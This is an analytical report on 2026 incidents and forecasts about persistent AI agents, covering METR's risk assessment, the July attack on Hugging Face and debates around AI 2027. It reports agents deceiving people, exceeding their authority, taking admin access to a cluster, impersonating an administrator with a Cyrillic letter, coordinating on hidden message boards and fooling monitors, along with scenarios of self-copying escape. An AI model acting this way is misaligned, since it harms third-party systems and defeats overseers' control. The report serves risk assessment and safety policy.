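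Scoring only the final result causes further problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can get a high score while doing something dangerous that nobody notices. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had this weakness because it checked only the flag. A capable agent can also get a low score because its tools are missing or its instructions conflict.

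Large groups of agents are harder still to test with a benchmark, because their behavior depends on how many agents there are, which models they use, what they can all write to, and how the first few behave. Vaid's networks of 256 agents show that researchers can run experiments at this scale. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems in those networks, so a single score for "safety in groups" would mean very little.

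Companies may also train models to do well on the tests. METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks reflect better models or models that have learned to game the benchmarks. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

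### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was the first assessment to cover the agents inside several companies. It examines Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly it was improving.

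METR asked whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it going against the company's defences. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises what it found:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
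| Motive: would they attempt something harmful? | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took extreme steps to gain lasting power. |
| Opportunity: could they succeed despite the safeguards? | Monitoring caught many cases, and the best models still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. But monitors varied in quality, and it was possible to disable or fool them. |

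To answer the last question, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model and got past the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

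METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. In its view, the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference between this approach and a threshold with the formula G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is what AI systems can do and C_control is people's ability to understand, watch and stop them. A capability threshold concerns only the first term, while METR looked at both. The formula is only a way of organising the question, because neither term has agreed units. METR's conclusion is a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, which another team could weigh differently.

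The companies took part voluntarily, which limited what METR could do. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned these removals only when it considered the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor important to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

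### What July did to the conclusion

METR's findings were two months old when it published them, a week after OpenAI's agents had started their first message board. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July exceeded their authority in order to succeed at hard tasks, much as METR's finding on motive would suggest. But they included a newer model that OpenAI had trained to work with other agents, so METR's assessment of the agents in February and March could not have covered everything they could do.

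Between July 13 and 19, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. The technology newsletter Platformer draws attention to this part of OpenAI's account, which received less notice than the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack was not a rogue deployment, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw this access as a step towards a group of agents taking over an AI company. It is hard to know how large a step it was, because the outside investigation did not cover this part of the attack and OpenAI has said little about it.

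METR claimed that agents couldn't survive a determined effort to stop them. The events of July were consistent with this, since OpenAI shut the research model down once it realised that its agents were responsible. But METR had assumed that a company would be investigating. OpenAI had missed the warning signs, and for most of July nobody was actively investigating the agents.

METR's finding on opportunity depended partly on models having to reason in language that a monitor could read, and that safeguard is also weakening. Astra's chain of thought is less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary text. But when a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people can't clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months." According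 to Liu, he was referring to an OpenAI model from the previous year whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but had not listed a second Frontier Risk Report among its publications by November 5.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The July attack has strengthened the case for letting outsiders work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack, which happened much earlier in development. The risk also depended on OpenAI's procedures, such as which agents it monitored and how staff responded to alarms, and testing a model alone cannot reveal these.

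*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators about the same access as employees who do similar work. Assessments would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators would examine how a company monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are. Companies could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make them look bad. By comparison, the outside investigators of the July attack could not question the research model or look directly at data from the affected systems.

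In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive has promised something similar. Also in October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Evaluators with better access still need to know what to look for. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk about auditing while companies make few structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Evaluators inside a company could at least collect some of the missing numbers. For instance, they could place a harmless message board where agents aren't supposed to communicate, then measure how many agents use it, how many report it, and how long staff take to notice it.

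## Objections from timeline-based forecasting, and the replies

METR's risk report assessed what agents inside AI companies could already do. Many people who worry about AI instead start by asking when it will become capable enough to escape human control, and they judge other events by how close they bring us to that moment. By that standard, even the attack on Hugging Face can look like a small event on the way to a much larger one.

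### How AI 2027 works

The leading example of this approach is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds models that are especially good at AI research in order to outpace China and its American rivals. Each model helps to make a better one, which speeds up research further.

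The scenario expresses this speed-up as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5. By January 2027 an improved Agent-1 could raise the multiplier to 2, and its successor, Agent-2, raises it to 3. Over the rest of that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all people at all tasks.

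A multiplier gets research to its limits sooner but doesn't remove them. If human researchers would have hit a hard limit after five to ten years, research sped up 100 times would hit it in 18 to 37 days. The danger is that models could become far more capable in that time while OpenBrain still has no way to check whether its training gave them the goals it intended. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes a later part of the story in which engineers find that their models have begun to deceive them and might go rogue. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect most methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

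AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows. It also says that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

### Where today's agents stand in it

Agents like today's appear early in the story. In mid-2025 they are unreliable personal assistants. By early 2026 Agent-1 writes code very well but resembles a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management. The training that taught it to code and browse the web has also made it a good hacker. Agent-1 matters to the story mainly because it speeds up research and because China may steal it.

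Escape first comes up in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The finding doesn't cover whether Agent-2 would want to. A month later, government officials notice that although each copy is a little worse than the best human hackers, thousands of copies could search for security flaws at once. In the scenario, then, numbers can make up for skill, but the officials are thinking of a weapon under human direction.

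AI 2027 describes nothing like the July attack in its account of 2026. Its fictional model, Agent-1, lies in a few rigged demonstrations, but in real use it causes nothing as extreme as the chatbot incidents of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's real agents broke into another company six months before the scenario's safety team starts to worry about escape.

### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts several times, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones. They have also used different milestones:

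- **Strong AGI** can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them.
- **An automated coder** is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **A superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

The dates below are medians, except in the last row. Only rows with the same milestone can be compared directly.

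| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Before April 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecast dates earlier, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

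The big change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance. They published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

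Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible. But anyone who had set priorities by these dates would have relaxed in late 2025 and hurried a year later, even though the agents' access to passwords and networks needed attention throughout.

### The Rogue Replication variant

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, by an outside writer, describes what might happen if many agents escaped early. It departs from the original AI 2027 scenario in mid-2026, when someone releases a freely downloadable model that can copy itself from server to server. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately set it loose with some starting cryptocurrency and instructions to make money.

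In the variant, about 100,000 copies are running without human oversight by November 2026. Of these, 70% exist to earn money, 20% carry out cyberattacks that began with state support, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are trying to do harm. Many still follow their owners' instructions, but the variant counts them as rogue because nobody can control them. They hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks on power grids and water plants fail. Governments could eliminate them only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. By spring 2027 there are about a million copies.

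The variant adds a long period in which moderately capable agents keep doing damage but can't take over. The constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the story ends with two blocs sharing power under a treaty instead of with American dominance.

The variant has done badly on numbers as a forecast for 2026. The self-copying agents known so far could barely earn fractions of a dollar. Its timing was closer, since agents did cause alarm in the middle of the year. But those were a company's own agents trying to pass tests. The variant is mainly useful for showing that someone can accept nearly all of *AI 2027* and still expect serious trouble from agents before AI takes over AI research.

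### Objection 1: catastrophe needs abilities that present agents lack

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* provides the best basis for this objection. The essay is about "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent would have to predict what people and organisations will do, persuade them, build coalitions, and carry out plans over years. The essay claims that AI agents will not pose an existential risk before they reach human level at strategic action, and that the risk is likely to follow soon afterwards. The agents would not need to be good at everything, because one that can't solve a Rubik's cube, for example, can pay someone who can.

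From this, a critic can argue as follows:

1. Only agents with strategic skill at about the level of the best human groups could cause a catastrophe that people were trying to prevent.
2. Present agents are far below that level.
3. People who want to prevent catastrophe should therefore concentrate on the later agents.

The essay supports the first premise only for existential risk. Extending that premise to smaller catastrophes and using it to set aside the incidents of 2026 are steps added in reconstructing the argument.

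The second premise has good support. METR found the agents it assessed in early 2026 much weaker at strategy and stealth than at software. In July, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI's grader did not perform.

The first premise is the weak one if "catastrophe" covers more than the permanent defeat of humanity. An attack that cut off power to several cities could kill many people even if the agents responsible had no longer-term plan. Such an attack depends more on skill at hacking than on skill at diplomacy. There is no evidence that present agents could cause harm on that scale against a determined response, and people could repair the known damage from this year's incidents. But the agents' lack of strategic skill is only part of the reason. They also had limited time and access, and they were not trying to cause disruption.

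The essay's definition also depends on the system around a model. Its author explained in the comments that an agent on a laptop would not count as strategically superhuman unless it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. One commenter doubted that even such groups have much power without large resources, but agreed that an AI with better strategy than people and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage. Reach gives agents resources, persistence makes long plans possible, and coordination lets agents divide the work. A company that tested only a single model's strategic skill would miss part of what the essay recommends looking for.

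The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that today's agents could wipe out humanity, but it doesn't justify neglecting the many harms that are worse than a stolen password and less severe than extinction.

### Objection 2: the near-term period will be short

If AI takes over AI research within a year or so, the period before then may seem too short to deserve much attention. Several well-informed people hold the main premise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ranks METR's report on Anthropic above all other news about AI risk from the past two years or so, including the attack on Hugging Face, which she helped investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human help, less than a year away. None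 of them concludes that present agents don't matter. This report adds that step to reconstruct the objection.

Cotra's calculation explains why doubling the pace of progress is such a large change. Suppose algorithms and computing power each contribute one unit of progress a month. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, the contribution from algorithms must triple from one unit to three. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where researchers' labour *L* and experimental computing power *E* matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(*L* × *E*). Tripling the rate with the same *E* requires nine times as much labour.

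Cotra allows for four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra's simple model and the staff's impressions agree only roughly, but that agreement makes the forecast of a short period hard to dismiss.

Timelines are still uncertain. METR thought the true increase in pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence. The methods Lifland and colleagues tried gave arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI performance on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended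 AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The objection doesn't follow even if the period is short, because risk depends on how many agents run as well as how long the period lasts. Suppose a company launches 10,000 runs in the first month and the monthly number doubles every three months. It will launch about 577,000 in one year, more than twice the 240,000 it would launch in two years at the original rate.

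A short period also makes groups of agents more important. Automated AI research would be done by many persistent agents working together inside an AI company, with access to its models and computers. In *AI 2027*, each OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of an AI team. The agents that gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster in July were already in the kind of system where automated research would take place. If a company can't keep such agents within their permissions, it is not ready to let their successors run its research.

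The remaining objection concerns which safety work to do. Some measures may stop working as models improve. Monitoring chains of thought, for example, may catch less if newer models reveal less in them. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has good reason to favour measures that would still work then.

### Objection 3: the companies can fix what went wrong

The agents at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI attacked real systems while their hacking filters were off. Some had impossible tasks, and others had false information about their surroundings. One objection is that, if companies correct these faults, the incidents are weak evidence of how agents will behave in properly run systems.

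This argument is also a reconstruction, although several writers come close to it. Melanie Mitchell objected that the agents had hacked because people told them to. But a writer can reject the word "rogue" and still take the danger seriously. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues, but he also finds parts of the incidents worrying. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, likewise accept that AI systems pose risks.

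There is good evidence that repairs help. OpenAI's models compromised infrastructure far less often when tested with the instructions and harness from its public products. Its newer model, Astra, did not attack the tempting security systems that GPT-5.6 Sol had often attacked.

But removing hacking exercises from every test would not have prevented all of the faults. The agents on DseWiki had no instructions to hack anything. According to an account that Moody quotes, they still made edits that looked like an administrator's, using a near-copy of the administrator's user name with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e".

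New faults can also appear faster than companies repair old ones. OpenAI's message board returned within a day of the server's repair, because the repair had not changed the model's behavior. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) blames sloppy training, which gave very persistent models impossible tasks. But he also counts three successive groups of agents at OpenAI, the second and third of which arose after the company had wiped out or interrupted the previous one. The UK trials, with internet access on and filters off, began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

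Companies may be able to fix each known fault without solving the whole problem. If the rate of serious new incidents per million runs falls quickly as companies make repairs, this objection will look much stronger. Outsiders can't calculate that rate today because companies don't publish the number of runs and may not find every incident.

### Objection 4: timelines already include events like these

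Someone who expects superhuman AI can also expect smaller disasters on the way. On this view, the argument about persistent agents describes an early stage of the usual forecast rather than a rival to it. No one appears to have formally raised this objection, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) shows how naturally the events can be read this way. It includes the agents' escapes in a review of the year since the publication of the book of the same name, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

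The objection is right that the two views are compatible, since an agent can be dangerous now and its successors far more dangerous later. If two forecasters each gave something like the July attack a 30% chance, the attack is no reason to prefer one over the other.

However, fitting an event into a forecast afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Larsen has said that he and his *AI 2027* co-authors didn't expect such plainly misaligned behaviour so soon. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she was very wrong about when she began investigating. She had imagined a few separate escapes, or perhaps helpers that one agent had launched, but found 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

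People who expect rapid progress were not the only ones surprised. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with two of their best-known critics, Kapoor and Narayanan, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Eight months later, agents with budgets for days of work were organising one another on a hidden message board. Both camps had played down the persistence and coordination these agents showed, although "long periods" is vague and the agents were still doing bounded tasks.

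The two views also lead to different responses to an incident. Someone who sees it only as a sign of what is coming will ask what it implies about later models, while someone who also cares about the present harm will ask which other people's systems the agents can reach and want those people told.

### What a warning shot is worth

A warning shot can change the minds of people who weren't persuaded by arguments. The economist Joshua Gans had been optimistic about AI and argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm, because the systems that might cause it could also be very useful. After reading the outside investigation, he wrote in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that the evidence had arrived much faster than he had imagined, and that there were no good options for dealing with it.

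Waiting for a warning shot is a reasonable policy only if:

- the first serious incident is one from which people can recover,
- someone notices it and traces it to its cause, and
- people have the time and will to act before something worse happens.

The July attack met the first condition. It eventually met the second, but OpenAI had seen an unauthorised message board in May and didn't realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until July 20. It is too early to judge whether the attack met the third. OpenAI paused some training and changed its monitoring, but restarted its largest run in late August.

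The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doubts that waiting for certainty is wise. In a 2025 reply to critics, it points to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 while others thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about. When something grows rapidly, the evidence that settles such an argument may arrive too late to be useful. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but it can't show that the risk from AI is growing in the same way.

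There may also be few good warning shots left. Cotra calls the July attack a major one that "might be the last one we get". *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, an interview by Patel (2026), includes a similar line: "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." One reason for concern is that people learn most from agents that are bad at hiding. The July agents left a huge written record and reasoned openly about breaking rules. If later agents leave less evidence, a fall in known incidents could mean either that agents behave better or that people catch them less often.

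People can also learn the wrong lesson from a warning. A company that sees the July attack as a problem with one server will repair only that server. It would learn more by also checking which other agents have shared storage, excess permissions or tasks they can't complete honestly.

### Objection 5: "before the threshold" is an unstable category

People concerned about agents argue that serious harm can come before AI reaches human-level generality or automates AI research. One objection, reconstructed here from disagreements over where current models stand, is that models don't pass all thresholds together. They can be far better than most people at finding security flaws and still be poor at choosing research questions. If "the threshold" can mean any of these, someone could always pick one that models haven't reached and say that the latest incident came before it.

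| Threshold | Models in the July attack | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | not rated Critical | OpenAI rates two models Critical |
| Anthropic's level for dramatically accelerated AI progress | a different company's rule | Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" it; Cotra thinks it already has |
| Superhuman AI researcher | not reached | not reached; Lifland and colleagues expect it in 2027 |
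| Strategically superhuman agents | not reached | not reached |

It can be hard to say when a model has crossed a threshold such as Anthropic's. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI automating that research. Both conditions require a judgment about what would have happened without AI.

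The objection is correct, and the argument has to be narrowed. METR's estimate covers the year to October 2026, so Anthropic's research was probably already speeding up when this year's incidents took place. The incidents therefore can't show what happens before AI begins to automate research, but they do show that agents can break into companies before AI fully replaces human researchers, which is still important.

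The category stays stable only if speakers name the threshold and the date. Anyone can check the claim that "the July agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had rated any model Critical for hacking." It also matters in practice, because safeguards triggered by that rating would have come too late. A safety team would learn very little from the same claim about an undefined "AGI."

### Resilience without a superintelligence timeline

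Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position doesn't depend on whether or when superintelligence arrives. It grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI will have small effects.

The November 2026 essay announcing STABL, a new research organisation, expects AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argues that the pace of this transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, AI may help to discover drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years. The essay proposes finding out which of these delays are necessary and reforming the institutions responsible for the rest.

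They chart views on two axes, how seriously someone takes AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, and place themselves among the relatively few who take both very seriously. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will sweep away every obstacle, a group they say includes both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

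For safety, they favour many layers of defence, of which alignment is only one and resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier used phishing to explain the idea. They argued that trying to stop AI from writing fraudulent emails would also block legitimate ones, so it is better to improve email filters and the security of recipients' computers.

This year's incidents give the approach some support. PyPI quickly removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and an open-source maintainer refused an agent's code in the UK trials. Neither defence depended on the model being aligned or on a forecast. But some outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and the agents at Hugging Face took control of machines faster than the company could lock them out.

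The AI Futures Project agrees that control without alignment is useful in the early stages, when AI is near human level, but expects it to fail later. It compares using ordinary security measures against a superintelligence to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. This is a real disagreement about the later stages, but the objection is much weaker for the near term, when the AI Futures Project itself considers such control appropriate.

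Resilience also gets more money than the word "neglected" suggests. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". But committing money does not guarantee working defences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of how America's critical infrastructure works, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. The reach of AI agents may therefore be growing faster than the defences around it.

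### Measures that all sides would support

The essay in Asterisk is the best evidence of common ground, because people with very different expectations wrote it together. They made several recommendations that this year's incidents have since made more pressing:

- **Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.** Developers should build controls that work even if alignment fails, and should not give a system enough power to cause a catastrophe.
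- **Keep AI from autonomous control of critical systems**, such as data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions.
- **Require openness.** Developers should disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors evaluate models during training as well as at the end, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- **Build expertise in government**, so that officials can evaluate models and respond to new developments.
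- **Watch for rapid progress in secret.** News of new abilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

They also supported alignment research, including ways to keep chains of thought readable. Auditing during training would have covered the stage when OpenAI's agents learned to use message boards, and quick reporting would have helped the host of DseWiki.

The joint essay predates the incidents and says little about groups of agents, but its principles imply some specific measures. If any agent may be misaligned, its passwords should expire when its task ends, and agents with separate tasks should not share places where they can write. Each agent should also have a way to report a broken task and stop. These steps are useful whether a superhuman AI researcher is one year away or thirty.

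### Where priorities conflict

The two camps agree on these measures, but this doesn't make their wider views compatible. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

The two sides disagree most sharply about slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can give people valuable time, but object to making it the main defence. Concern about present agents doesn't settle this, because a pause in training would leave existing agents running with their current permissions, and better permissions would not make a much more capable successor safe.

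They also disagree about access to powerful models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want society to prepare for that. Lifland and colleagues worry that China could steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and perhaps its weights, so they put more weight on secrecy and security. In the Rogue Replication story, a freely available model starts the crisis, and governments respond by monitoring computing power and making cloud companies check their customers' identities. Such checks might hinder self-copying agents, but they would have done little about the July attack, because those agents were running on OpenAI's own systems.

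Both camps wrote in Asterisk that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, in part because defenders can use it. But an agent needs access to a hospital's or bank's records and tools to be useful there, and that access also increases the harm it can do. Limiting access makes the agent safer but less useful, and the camps' shared principle about critical systems addresses this trade-off only in the most extreme cases.

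Finally, safety teams have limited time. Someone who expects fully automated AI research next year may want them to work on aligning a system that doesn't exist yet, while someone more concerned about this year's agents may want them to search old logs for hidden message boards. The two kinds of work overlap when the logs come from agents already doing AI research, so those agents are a sensible place for both to start.
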